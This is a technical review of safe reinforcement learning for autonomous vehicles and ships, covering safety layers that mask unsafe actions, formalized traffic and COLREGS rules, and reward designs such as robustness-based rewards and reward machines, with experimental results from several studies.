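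### Verifying an action in traffic

A typical masking layer for driving goes through the following loop:

1. It predicts every position that each of the other road users could reach in the next few seconds.
2. For each action, it calculates the ego vehicle's trajectory and attaches a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill.
3. It accepts the action if the whole trajectory avoids the predicted positions and meets any rules in the specification, and it masks the action otherwise.
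4. The policy chooses among the accepted actions. If there are none, the vehicle carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that the layer has already verified.

The first step, *set-based prediction*, computes all the positions another car could reach within assumed limits on its motion. For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) that can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s² will be between 38 and 97 m further on after 2.7 seconds, whereas a prediction of its most likely path would place it at 67.5 m. The length of this range grows with the square of time, from 8 m after one second to 58 m after 2.7 seconds. The set also has to include the car's own length and any lane changes. If the ego vehicle avoids the whole set, it cannot hit the car, whatever the other driver does within the assumed limits.

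These limits determine how cautious the vehicle is and whether the guarantee holds. If they are too wide, the predicted sets fill the road and leave the ego vehicle hardly any room. If they are too narrow, a real driver can leave the set, and the layer may approve an action that ends in a collision. Traffic rules can make the sets smaller. For example, a prediction tool can assume that nobody drives backwards on a motorway. This rule restricts only the other drivers in the prediction, not the ego vehicle, and the guarantee no longer covers collisions with a driver who breaks it. Researchers often accept this weaker property, *legal safety*, under which the ego vehicle must not cause a collision but may be involved in one that somebody else causes.

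The fail-safe manoeuvre is necessary because a trajectory can be free of collisions for 2.7 seconds and still end in a position from which a crash is unavoidable. The layer therefore attaches to each action a manoeuvre that ends in a lasting safe state. At the next decision, it either finds a new action with its own fail-safe manoeuvre or uses the previous manoeuvre. Krasowski and colleagues prove by induction that a vehicle that starts in a safe state has a safe plan at every later step.

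A manoeuvre that avoids collisions can still be illegal. For example, the motorway rules that Maierhofer and colleagues formalized prohibit unnecessary braking, but a layer may brake hard where a human driver would see no reason to slow down, because its wide predictions leave no verified alternative. To guarantee compliance as well, the layer must check the fail-safe manoeuvre against the traffic rules, or the rules must give emergency manoeuvres priority.

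### Experiments on roads

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a left turn at an intersection without traffic lights. The ego vehicle had to avoid another car, a pedestrian or both, and could choose among two strengths of braking, constant speed and acceleration. The specification was

¬*collision* U *goal*

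which means that no collision occurs before the ego vehicle reaches its goal. Bouton and colleagues required a probability above 0.9999.

Before training, the researchers divided positions into 2 m steps and vehicle speeds into 2 m/s steps. For each state and action, they calculated the highest achievable probability of meeting the specification after taking that action. Both during and after training, the policy could only choose actions whose probability was above a threshold. If there were none, the vehicle took the safest available action, which was hard braking in the scenario with both a car and a pedestrian. This is a form of masking, but it uses a probabilistic model of the other road users instead of considering all their possible movements.

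The specification is a temporal-logic formula, but it contains no traffic rule. The simulated car gives way to pedestrians and, when turning left, to other vehicles, but the formula doesn't require the ego vehicle to do either. A policy that turns in front of a car with the right of way satisfies the formula as long as the two vehicles don't collide.

Bouton and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of each policy. With both a car and a pedestrian present, the constrained policy had no collisions and took 28.5 time steps on average to complete the turn. An unconstrained policy took 22.2 steps and collided in 0.96 percent of the runs, and hand-written driving rules took 42.1 steps and collided in 3.62 percent. With only a car present, the constraint slowed the policy from 14.8 to 22.4 steps, but with only a pedestrian it sped the policy up from 22.7 to 17.2. Adjusting the reward did not achieve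 the same combination of speed and safety. When they set the collision penalty to five times the reward for arriving, the unconstrained policy never left its starting position.

The probability of 0.9999 applies to each action and assumes that the vehicle drives as safely as possible afterwards. But at the next step the policy may again take any action above the threshold. If each of 28 decisions added a risk of just under 1 in 10,000, the risk for the whole turn could approach 28 in 10,000. The absence of collisions suggests that the actual risk was much lower. The 0.9999 figure also depends on the model of the other road users, which Bouton and colleagues stress has to be conservative.

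#### Lane changes on motorways

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) applied masking to real traffic from the highD recordings, each about 12 seconds long. In each recording, the ego vehicle replaced one of the recorded vehicles and had that vehicle's final position as its goal. The policy could change left, change right or continue in its lane. The safety layer tested trajectories of up to 2.7 seconds followed by full braking. If it could not verify any of them, a cruise control that always keeps a safe distance took over.

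The layer's collision check also enforces the safe-distance rule, because every action must leave the ego vehicle enough room to brake. The distance formula has the same form as the one in rule R_G1. With the study's reaction time of 0.32 s and deceleration of 11.5 m/s², a car travelling at 108 km/h behind one travelling at 90 km/h needs about 22 m, slightly less than the 24 m given by Maierhofer and colleagues' parameters. Policies with the layer never violated the safe distance, while the recorded human drivers sometimes did. The layer doesn't check speed limits, the duty to keep right or the ban on passing on the right, so a policy could break all three rules and the layer would still treat its actions as safe.

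Krasowski and colleagues trained two types of neural network, one with memory of earlier observations and one without. For the network with memory, the safety layer reduced the share of test scenarios in which the vehicle caused a collision from 1.3 percent to zero, and the share in which it reached the goal from 95.0 to 87.5 percent. For the network without memory, collisions fell from 0.8 percent to zero, and the share of scenarios in which the vehicle reached the goal fell from 97.1 to 75.4 percent. The figures exclude collisions that other vehicles caused, for example by driving into the ego vehicle from behind, because recorded cars cannot react to it.

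Training with the layer converged in one million steps instead of three million. But each step took almost 50 times as long because the layer had to generate and check trajectories for all actions, so training took about 16 times as long overall.

#### Urban intersections

Two years later, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, extended the method to three intersections in Aachen, using the inD drone recordings. The policy chose from 63 regular actions, each a combination of lane, direction at the intersection and acceleration. The safety layer attached a fail-safe manoeuvre to each action, either braking to a standstill or accelerating out of the intersection and then braking.

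This layer covers more traffic law. It enforces safe distances and the speed limit, and it removes directions of travel that the road doesn't permit. At the intersection, it only prevents collisions, by keeping the ego vehicle out of any area where its path crosses another vehicle's if the other vehicle could be there at the same time. There are no traffic lights, signs or right-of-way rules, and the researchers removed pedestrians and cyclists from the data. They also left out a fourth, more complex junction, where the ego vehicle mostly stood still without information from lights and signs.

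To see which checks mattered, Krasowski and colleagues also trained policies with only part of the safety layer. The table gives the share of test scenarios in which each policy reached the goal, with its collision rate in brackets. The baseline policy still had a filter against impossible or prohibited manoeuvres.

| Safety checks | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
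| Lanes only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Intersection only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Lanes and intersection | 29.9% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.0%) | 28.8% (0.0%) |

Only the full layer prevented all collisions caused by the ego vehicle, but it lowered the goal-reaching rate by 19 to 46 percentage points. At the first two locations, the lane checks reduced these collisions and raised the goal-reaching rate, probably because the policy had fewer bad actions to try. At Heckstraße, they made both measures slightly worse.

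Most of the downside comes from how the layer treats intersections. It blocks the ego vehicle if another car could reach the crossing area, even if that car has to give way. The ego vehicle in effect yields to everyone, which is stricter than the law and may hold up the traffic behind it. Krasowski's dissertation warns of this kind of result, citing a standstill at an urban intersection as an example of an only trivially safe action.

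Adding traffic rules to the layer could therefore make the vehicle less cautious. If the layer assumed that other drivers obey give-way signs, it could ignore many of the conflicts that now block the ego vehicle. Krasowski and colleagues expect this improvement and report that preliminary experiments at the omitted junction support it. The guarantee would then depend on other drivers obeying the signs.

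### Temporal-logic rules with a guarantee: ships

The study that guarantees compliance with temporal-logic traffic rules is about ships rather than cars. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) formalized the collision-avoidance rules of the COLREGS, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. These rules assign roles to two ships on a collision course. A *give-way* vessel must change course, and a *stand-on* vessel must keep its course and speed.

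The study uses six rules:

- R₁: in an emergency, the ego vessel performs a last-minute manoeuvre until the danger is over.
- R₂: the ego vessel keeps to a safe speed.
- R₃: if it has to give way to a crossing vessel, it turns right.
- R₄: if it meets another vessel head-on, it turns right.
- R₅: if it overtakes, it turns clearly to one side.
- R₆: if it is the stand-on vessel, it does not turn.

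The simulated ship cannot exceed a safe speed, so R₂ needs no check. In the study's rulebook, R₁ has the highest priority, R₃ to R₅ rank equally below it, and R₆ comes last. Ranking R₆ below R₃ to R₅ matters if the other ship changes course and the ego vessel, which had to hold its course until then, suddenly has to give way.

The formulas include deadlines. With the study's parameters, the crossing rule is

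G( *persistent crossing* → F[0, 130 s]( *crossing manoeuvre* ) ∧ F[60 s, 200 s]( ¬*collision possible* ) )

A crossing is persistent if it is likely to last for the 60-second reaction time. The ego vessel must then make the required manoeuvre within 130 seconds, and the two ships must no longer be on a collision course at some point between 60 and 200 seconds.

#### From formulas to a mask

Checking such formulas directly for every action would take a lot of work, because they refer to several minutes of future movement. Krasowski and Althoff instead build a *statechart*, a diagram of modes and the conditions for switching between them. It has one mode for open water, one for each of the four encounter roles in R₃ to R₆, and one for emergencies. They prove that for two ships at most one encounter role can apply at a time, and that a ship satisfies the whole rulebook if it behaves as each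 mode requires. The layer can therefore determine the mask from the current mode alone.

In open water, no rule applies, and the policy can combine any of seven accelerations with any of seven turning rates. When the ego vessel has to give way, the policy can choose among the turns that begin a verified manoeuvre. When the ego vessel is the stand-on vessel, the only permitted action is to keep its course and speed. In an emergency, the policy also has only one action, and a separate controller steers the ship.

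To find these manoeuvres, the layer searches a tree of possible movements in 40-second segments. Each manoeuvre begins with a turn of at least 20 degrees, which is large enough for the other crew to recognize. If one segment doesn't resolve the encounter, the search adds another, in which the ship either keeps turning or sails straight on at the same or a higher speed. The search stops at the shortest length at which a manoeuvre works, or when the manoeuvres reach 200 seconds. A manoeuvre works if the areas that the two ships occupy never overlap and the ships are no longer on a collision course at the end.

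In this search, the layer assumes that the other ship keeps its course and speed. The COLREGS require this of a ship that is being overtaken or is the stand-on vessel in a crossing. In a head-on encounter, the other ship should also turn right, so the assumption makes the ego vessel turn further than necessary. The layer uses set-based prediction only for emergencies, when it can no longer rely on the other ship to comply. It calculates everywhere the other ship could be during the next 180 seconds and declares an emergency if the ego vessel would enter this area if it held its course.

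The emergency controller has three responses. If the other ship is ahead and approaching, the ego vessel turns by 90 degrees. If the other ship is almost behind and still far away, a short acceleration may be enough. Otherwise, the ego vessel steers towards a position behind the other ship's stern. Krasowski and Althoff cannot prove that these responses are correct, because the COLREGS require a ship to minimize the risk without defining what this means. Their proof therefore covers compliance with the encounter rules, but they show the absence of collisions only in experiments.

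#### The experiment

Dangerous encounters are rare in recorded shipping data, so Krasowski and Althoff constructed 2,000 of them and used 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing. The ego vessel was a 175 m long container ship. It started 2 to 3.5 km from the point where the two ships would come closest, and the other ship followed a nearly straight course. For a second test, the researchers extracted 49 critical encounters from one month of ship-tracking data off the US coast.

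The researchers compared three kinds of policy. The baseline received rewards for progress and penalties for collisions. The rule-reward policy also received a penalty, based on the other ship's distance, direction and speed, meant to encourage compliance with the COLREGS. The third policy had the same reward as the rule-reward policy but trained with the safety layer. They trained each kind ten times with different random seeds, for three million steps each time. They also tested the first two kinds with the layer switched on only after training.

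| Policy | Layer | Goal reached, constructed | Collisions | Violations per episode | Goal reached, recorded | Collisions | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 83.1% | 0.41% | 0.75 |
| Rule-reward | None | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 |
| Baseline | After training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 78.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule-reward | After training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 82.4% | 0% | 0 |
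| Safe | During training and test | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 78.2% | 0% | 0 |

In the constructed encounters, the policy trained with the safety layer reached its goal 86.3 percent of the time, with no violations and no collisions. Its success rate was about four percentage points lower than the rule-reward policy's, and its episodes were about a fifth longer. The layer reduced performance much less than it did at the Aachen intersections, probably because a ship on the open sea has plenty of room to turn and only one other ship to avoid.

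The rule-reward policy still broke the rules, and on the recorded encounters it did so slightly more often than the baseline. Its 2.24 violations per episode include every 10-second step in which a stand-on vessel fails to hold its course, so a single offence can be counted several times. The comparison also doesn't test the formulas as a reward, because the added penalty was calculated separately.

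### Adding or removing the layer after training

A developer could save a lot of computation by training a policy without the layer and adding the layer before deployment. In the constructed ship encounters, doing so removed all violations and collisions, but the ships reached their goals only about half as often. The rate fell from 86.8 to 44.0 percent for the baseline and from 90.7 to 47.6 percent for the rule-reward policy. Krasowski and Althoff suspect that the layer steered the ships into situations that the policies had rarely or never met in training. The emergency controller also acted in about 10 percent of the time steps, compared with 6 percent for the policy trained with the layer.

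On the 49 recorded encounters, the loss was only about 5 percentage points for the baseline and 2 for the rule-reward policy. These encounters were easier, and the emergency controller was active in only 2 to 3 percent of the steps. With the layer on, the three kinds of policy did not differ significantly in goal-reaching, but the test set may be too small to detect a real difference.

The motorway experiment gave a similar result to the recorded encounters. When Krasowski and colleagues added the layer to policies trained without it, both types of network reached the goal in 87 percent of the scenarios. Of the two policies trained with the layer, one also reached the goal in 87 percent and the other in 75 percent. Most of these scenarios need no lane change, so the layer seldom needs to push the vehicle off its intended course, and an intervention has only a few seconds to cause further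 problems. The results suggest that adding the layer after training reduces performance only slightly if the layer rarely intervenes. The reduction is greatest in dense or dangerous traffic, where the layer is also most useful.

The motorway policies trained with the safety layer caused collisions in 23 and 27 percent of the test scenarios once it was removed, compared with about 1 percent for policies that had never had it. The layer had blocked dangerous actions during training, so the policies had no experience of their consequences. If such a layer fails during a drive, the policy alone is therefore a poor substitute, and the vehicle needs an independent fallback.

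### From two ships to road traffic

The guarantee at sea assumes two power-driven ships on open water, with no fixed obstacles or traffic lanes. It also assumes that the ego vessel knows the other ship's position and movement exactly and that no encounter rule applies at the start. The ego vessel chooses from a limited set of discrete actions.

The assumption that only two ships meet is the hardest to relax. With a third ship, the COLREGS can require the ego vessel to hold its course for one ship and turn away from the other, and no rule sets which duty comes first. Krasowski and Althoff conclude that the regulations need to change before anyone can verify compliance in such cases.

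On roads, several vehicles and several rules are almost always relevant at once. Even one other car can bring rules into conflict, as in the earlier example where the ego vehicle may neither pass a slow car on the right nor drive slowly itself. A statechart with one mode per rule is no longer enough, because nine motorway rules can apply in up to 512 combinations. A road version would need an explicit priority order for conflicting rules and a way to check many rules together.

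Perfect observation is also unrealistic in road traffic. The layer would have to enlarge its predicted sets by the possible measurement error and allow for vehicles that might be hidden behind a lorry or a building. Both changes leave the ego vehicle less room. There is also less time to calculate, since the ship had 10 seconds between decisions, while the policy at the Aachen intersections could make a new one every 0.4 seconds.

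The discrete actions make verification feasible but exclude all actions in between, such as a slightly gentler turn that might also be legal. Continuous control allows infinitely many actions, so the layer cannot check them one at a time. Krasowski and Althoff suggest computing sets of compliant states and correcting the policy's choice by projection.

Even if all these assumptions held, the proof would show only that the actions the layer permits comply with the rules, not that a compliant action always exists. The researchers chose the time limits and distances by hand so that the rules could be satisfied, and they leave it to future research to prove that these values always work. If the layer recognizes an encounter too late, for example, an emergency can begin in the middle of a give-way manoeuvre.

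The goal of a fail-safe manoeuvre is clearer on the road than at sea. A car can stop in its lane or follow another at a safe distance, and researchers can define and verify both states. The COLREGS describe no equivalent state for ships.

### A language model as the driver

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) includes formalized road rules in its safety check, although its driver is a large language model, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A program describes the road, the ego vehicle and the surrounding traffic in words. The model returns a ranked list of actions, each combining a change of speed with a choice of lane, such as stopping while staying in the current lane.

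The system translates each action into a formula in a version of LTL for finite trajectories and combines it with the formalized traffic rules. It calculates which states the ego vehicle can reach without a collision while satisfying the combined formula. If there are no such states at some point within the planning horizon, the system rejects the action and tries the next one on the list. Once an action passes, the system either sends it to the vehicle's controller or gives the calculated states to a trajectory planner, which limits its search to them. If no action passes or the language model doesn't respond in time, the vehicle follows a fail-safe trajectory.

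This is a form of action replacement in which the policy supplies the substitute actions itself. The layer doesn't depend on how the ranking was produced, so a policy trained by reinforcement learning could replace the language model. The 2022 survey by Krasowski and colleagues describes an early safety layer for reinforcement learning, from 2018, that also worked through a ranked list.

The check is more reliable when it rejects an action than when it approves one. Calculating the exact set of reachable states is generally infeasible, so Lin and colleagues use a slightly larger set that encloses it. If the larger set is empty, no safe and legal trajectory exists. If it isn't empty, it may still contain only states that the vehicle cannot reach by driving legally. The trajectory planner therefore has to find a concrete path, and if it can't, the vehicle follows the fail-safe trajectory.

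The strength of the guarantee also depends on how the system predicts other drivers' movements. Lin and colleagues tested it with set-based predictions and with predictions of the most likely movements, but only the set-based ones cover a driver who does something unusual. They describe the resulting actions as provably safe and legally compliant "where possible". The system must therefore always avoid collisions, but it may break a traffic rule if it has no legal option.

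## Rewarding compliance during training

A safety layer overrules the policy during the drive. Researchers can also put the traffic rules into the reward, so that the policy learns during training to prefer legal driving. Many researchers use neither method. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, finds that most training pipelines optimize for task success without an explicit rule check, so nobody knows whether the resulting manoeuvres are legal.

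Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020), in *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*, give a reason to prefer rewards. If a program replaces every forbidden action, the policy never learns the rules, and its behaviour may change unpredictably once the program is removed. The motorway policies in the previous section are consistent with this, since they caused collisions in about a quarter of the scenarios after researchers removed their safety layer. With a reward, every action stays available, and the policy learns how much reward it loses by breaking a rule.

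### The price of a violation

The simplest design subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the vehicle breaks a rule. It works with any rule that a monitor can evaluate as true or false, and designers don't have to compare violations measured in different units, such as metres and kilometres per hour. However, the amount is hard to choose. Suppose the vehicle loses one unit of reward for each second of travel, and breaking a speed limit saves ten seconds. Speeding then increases the vehicle's reward if the total penalty is below ten. A penalty of 12 deters speeding on this road, but on a road twice as long, speeding saves 20 seconds and the same penalty is too small.

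Penalizing each second of a violation solves the problem of length but creates a problem with speed. The table shows a 10 km stretch with a limit of 130 km/h. The fixed penalty is 0.3 units per second of speeding, and the graded penalty is 0.01 units per second for each km/h above the limit.

| Speed | Time saved (= reward gained) | Fixed penalty | Graded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 km/h | 20 | 77 | 26 |
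| 160 km/h | 52 | 68 | 68 |
| 180 km/h | 77 | 60 | 100 |
| 200 km/h | 97 | 54 | 126 |

The fixed penalty deters moderate speeding but makes extreme speeding worthwhile, because a faster car spends less time on the road and is penalized for fewer seconds. The break-even speed is 130 × 1.3, or 169 km/h. The graded penalty exceeds the gain at every speed above the limit, as would any penalty with a rate above 1/130 units per km/h. This is a good reason to base the reward on robustness, which measures how far the speed exceeds the limit.

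A designer could instead make the fixed penalty very large, but the size needed to deter violations also depends on how likely they are. If a risky manoeuvre gains one unit of reward and ends in a violation once in a thousand attempts, only a penalty above 1,000 deters it. Penalties of that size can stop the vehicle from driving at all, as when the unconstrained policy of Bouton and colleagues never left its starting position.

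*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) tries to balance the two dangers. Its reward penalizes violations strongly, gives a moderate bonus for correct stops, such as at red lights, and deducts the same amount for unnecessary stops. The deduction matters because a bonus for complying can encourage a policy to create occasions to comply. Li and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for each mess it removes and learns to make messes first. In the 2026 study, rewards that changed in steps with the distance to the stopping point did not produce consistent compliance, so the researchers added a *virtual leader*, an imaginary vehicle ahead that makes the ego vehicle brake as it would behind a real one.

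*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) trains a model that turns camera images and text into driving controls. The model first imitates expert drivers, then learns by reinforcement from a reward that combines several rules. An action scores +1 for each rule it satisfies, −1 for each rule it violates and 0 for each rule that doesn't apply. The reward averages the scores of the rules that apply, adds a small bonus for the share satisfied, and penalizes deviations from the expert's controls.

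The zero keeps the policy from earning reward for a rule that it satisfies only vacuously. But because the reward is an average, a violation is penalized less when more rules apply, as in complicated situations. Leaving the bonus aside, breaking the only applicable rule lowers the reward from 1 to −1, while breaking one of four lowers it from 1 to 0.5, a quarter of the loss.

*Learning to Obey Traffic Rules using Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff, 2022) treats the rules as constraints on the optimization instead of terms in the reward. In general, a constrained learner maximizes the driving reward while keeping the expected amount of violation below a limit. The designer chooses that limit, which is easier to discuss with a lawyer than a penalty in units of reward. Wang and colleagues tested their method on the highD motorway recordings and report that it improves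 compliance. However, the constraint applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still break a rule on a particular drive.

### Robustness as the reward

Li and colleagues use the robustness of the whole trajectory as the reward. The designer writes the formula that determines the reward and does not have to tune separate bonuses and penalties for each part of the task. The reward is also graded, so it distinguishes slight violations from gross ones even before the learner has found a compliant trajectory.

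Because "always" takes the minimum margin over a drive, the robustness may not reflect the policy's progress. Suppose the limit is 130 km/h and five readings from a drive are 125, 150, 145, 145 and 140 km/h. The margins are 5, −20, −15, −15 and −10, so the robustness is −20. On the next attempt the policy again reaches 150 km/h but then slows down, giving readings of 125, 150, 125, 120 and 120 km/h. The margins are now 5, −20, 5, 10 and 10. The number of illegal readings has fallen from four to one, but the robustness is still −20.

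The learner gets no credit for the improvement. Once the car has reached 150 km/h, the reward also gives it no incentive to slow down, since driving the rest of the way at 149 km/h would not lower the score. Credit is hard to assign even when the score does change. Li and colleagues can calculate the score only at the end of an episode, and they use this single value to update the policy for every time step.

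Using robustness as the reward can also encourage needlessly slow driving. Under a 130 km/h limit, the margin is 50 km/h at a speed of 80 km/h but only 10 km/h at 120 km/h. Both speeds are equally legal, but a policy trained on this rule alone learns to drive very slowly because a larger margin earns more reward. A designer can cap the reward at zero so that all legal speeds are equally good, but the reward then no longer falls as the car approaches the limit.

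Averaging robustness over drives also lets large margins on some drives offset violations on others. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) gives this as its reason for not maximizing expected robustness. Suppose one policy stays 10 km/h below the speed limit on half its drives and exceeds it by 2 km/h on the other half. Its average robustness is 4. Another policy always stays 1 km/h below the limit, so its average is 1. Maximizing expected robustness favors the first policy, even though only the second always obeys the limit.

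### Rewards from partial trajectories

In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019) address the credit assignment problem by scoring short segments of a trajectory. For a formula of the form "always φ", they drop the outer "always" and calculate, at each time step, how well the rest of the segment satisfies φ, which gives each state its own reward. In the speeding example, the first attempt receives 5, −20, −15, −15 and −10, for a total of −55. The second receives 5, −20, 5, 10 and 10, for a total of 10, so the rewards show both that the drive improved and where.

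Balakrishnan and Deshmukh tested the method on two control tasks, one of them balancing a pole on a moving cart. A conventional reward gives one unit for every step in which the pole stays up and the cart stays near the middle. Policies can exploit this by drifting slowly sideways, because the episode ends before the cart has gone too far. They instead required the cart always to stay close to the centre with the pole nearly upright, and eventually to come almost to rest. With segments of 15 steps, the policy soon learned to balance the pole for longer than one trained with the conventional reward.

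Segment length limits which rules the reward can represent. The highD recordings have 25 frames per second, so 15 steps cover 0.6 seconds. The safe-distance rule R_G1 gives the ego vehicle 3 seconds, or 75 steps, to restore the gap after a cut-in. A monitor with only 0.6 seconds of traffic data cannot determine whether a car cut in two seconds ago or ten. Longer segments solve this, but they delay the reward and again make it difficult to work out which action caused it.

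### Automata that track progress through a rule

To comply with some rules, such as R_G1, a policy needs information about the past. If the required distance is 32 m, a gap of 15 m is legal one second after another car cuts in but illegal after four seconds, even if the positions and speeds are identical. If the policy and critic receive only positions and speeds, the penalty appears random, and the critic cannot learn a reliable value for the state.

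A *reward machine* supplies the missing memory. It consists of a few modes, events that switch between them, and a reward for each switch. For R_G1, the machine could have a normal mode and a grace mode. The start of a cut-in switches it to grace mode and sets a clock to zero, and after 3 seconds it returns to normal mode. A short gap reduces the reward only in normal mode. The policy observes the mode, the clock, and the traffic, so the reward depends only on what it currently observes. Reinforcement learning algorithms generally assume this condition, known as the *Markov property*.

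The machine can also encode preferences that are not in the formula. R_G1 lets the ego vehicle accelerate towards the other car during the grace period, but a designer could add a small penalty for every second spent too close in the grace mode. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines for this kind of control. Earlier methods for timed rules mostly gave a reward of 1 for satisfying the specification and 0 otherwise, whereas these machines can penalize delay and reward timely actions. In the paper's illustration, a taxi in a small grid world has to pick up a passenger before a deadline and drive slowly. The learner handled the timing better than one with an ordinary reward machine. However, it stores a separate value for each combination of state and action, which would be impractical for the continuous positions and speeds of motorway traffic.

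*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* uses neural networks instead and includes a case in the highway-env simulator. The reward machines are small and written by hand, and STL is used only for the events that trigger transitions. The paper argues that automatic translation from logic tends to produce large automata that obscure the task. It also keeps the event formulas short, because the robustness of a long formula gives little information about the outcome until the episode is nearly over. Several machines can run in parallel, with their rewards combined in a weighted sum, so the designer still has to choose a weight for each rule.

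Bozkurt and colleagues do automate the translation, and their method accepts any STL formula. They tested it on five simulated control tasks, including robot arms and a robot hand. The robot had to move to one side and then to the other without leaving a safe range. In a harder version, it also had to return to the centre within 30 time steps of each visit. The competing policies received robustness as the reward at every step. Some also received the last 5, 50 or 500 positions as input, while others used a neural network with memory.

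Without the deadline, the reward machine led to full compliance and beat the competitors in four of the five environments. Adding the deadline made the competitors do much worse, but the reward machine still reached optimal or nearly optimal satisfaction rates. An explicit clock therefore worked much better than even a complete record of the episode.

None of these tasks involves traffic, where the memory could become a bottleneck. Each pending deadline may need its own entry in the machine's list, which could hold 50 entries in the experiments. On a busy motorway, every car that cuts in starts a new deadline, and other rules may create more.

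### Training a whole road network with and without rules

Talamini and colleagues ran one of the most direct comparisons of driving with and without rules in the reward. They simulated 40 cars on a network of 12 one-way road sections and 9 intersections without traffic lights. The same policy drove all the cars. Its three rules are simple conditions without temporal operators:

- near or inside an intersection, a car may not exceed a speed of 10, where the maximum is 50;
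- a car must keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead;
- a car may not stay in the left lane if the lane to its right is free as far as the driver can see.

At each time step, a car's reward was its speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus a weight for every rule it was breaking. The weight was 1 in one condition and 0 in the other. Collisions had no separate penalty, but a crashed car stood still and received no reward. The researchers trained each policy 20 times and compared the conditions in two setups, one where crashed cars disappeared after a while and one where they started driving again.

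The policies trained with rules drove more slowly, had fewer collisions, and varied less in speed from car to car. Wrecks blocked the way of the policies trained without rules and kept them from becoming as fast as they could have. Talamini and colleagues then tested the trained policies with 10 to 80 cars. Without rules, collisions kept rising with traffic. With rules, they stayed much lower, but above a certain density, congestion kept additional cars from increasing the total distance travelled.

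The study reports speeds, collisions and total rewards, but not how often the cars broke each rule. Fewer collisions suggest more compliance but don't measure it, and the reward may favour speeding near intersections. Suppose lengths are in metres and speeds in metres per second. Near an intersection, a car earns 0.2 per step at the permitted speed and 1 − 1 = 0 at full speed. Each step lasts 0.2 seconds, so a restricted stretch of 20 m takes ten steps at 10 m/s and two at 50 m/s. Over ten steps, the slow car earns 2, while the fast car earns nothing for two steps and then 1 per step on the open road beyond, for a total of 8. Only the risk of a crash and the penalties for breaking other rules give the car a reason to slow down.

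Talamini and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage. They describe the rules as guidelines, and give the example of a driver who can avoid a collision only by overtaking illegally. But the reward doesn't distinguish between this driver and one who speeds to save time. In both cases, the violation is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the penalty.

### A curriculum with traffic rules

In *Graph-Based Autonomous Driving with Traffic-Rule-Enhanced Curriculum Learning*, Peiss, Wohlgemuth and colleagues (2023) trained a driving policy on recorded traffic, using traffic rules written in temporal logic and a *curriculum*, a sequence of tasks that become gradually harder. The policy controlled steering and acceleration in 19,366 scenarios from the highD dataset, of which the researchers kept 10 percent for testing. It had to reach a goal up to 100 m ahead, and by the end of the curriculum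 the goal was on a randomly chosen lane. The surrounding cars followed their recorded paths without reacting, so only the ego vehicle could act to avoid collisions.

Both curricula had four stages. One began with at most one other vehicle and raised the maximum to 10, 20 and then 30. The other had dense traffic from the start and made only the driving task harder. The researchers trained policies on each curriculum with and without three rules from the 2020 motorway set: safe distance, unnecessary braking and maximum speed. In the versions with rules, the policy received each rule's robustness, scaled between −1 and 1, as an input and as part of the reward.

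The rules had small weights. In the final stage, each rule added 0.02 times its robustness to the reward at every step, while reaching the goal added 4 and leaving the road subtracted 4. A collision subtracted 4 in the curriculum with increasing traffic and 2 in the one with dense traffic. An episode lasted up to 150 steps of 0.04 seconds, so completely violating one rule for a whole episode would have subtracted at most 3. A one-second violation with a robustness of −0.1 subtracted 0.05, an eightieth of the reward for reaching the goal. With these weights, the rules can steer the policy towards legal driving when it has several ways to reach the goal, but they cannot outweigh the goal when the two conflict.

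Adding the rules made training more stable. In the curriculum with increasing traffic, the share of episodes that reached the goal fell sharply at the start of the second stage only when the rules were left out. In both curricula, the policies trained with rules reached the goal more often in the final stage. Collisions stayed about the same in one curriculum and became slightly more frequent in the other, which is disappointing because the reward includes the safe distance.

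Peiss and colleagues do not report how often the policies complied. They also added the rules to the policy's inputs and its reward at the same time, so it is unclear which caused the improvement. For example, the distance robustness measures how close the car is to the one ahead in relation to both speeds, and this information could help the policy reach the goal even if the reward did not include the traffic rules.

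### A critic inside a conventional planner

Huang and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a critic for a conventional motion planner, rather than a driving policy in the usual sense. The planner compares possible trajectories over the next two seconds and chooses the one with the lowest cost. The critic replaces part of the cost function. It is trained on the robustness of a traffic rule and estimates how well the vehicle will comply with that rule if it continues from a given state with the same planner.

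The planner needs this estimate in situations like the example from the background section, where the ego vehicle is beside a truck and 3.6 seconds from a no-overtaking sign. A cost function that checks only the next two seconds does not favor braking and dropping back. If the critic has learned that being beside a truck near a sign usually ends badly, it raises the cost of trajectories that keep the vehicle there.

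Dividing the work between a planner and a critic avoids random driving early in training, because the planner produces drivable trajectories from the start, even if the critic's estimates are still useless. The result is also easier to inspect, because an engineer can map the critic's values over the road and see which positions it rates as risky.

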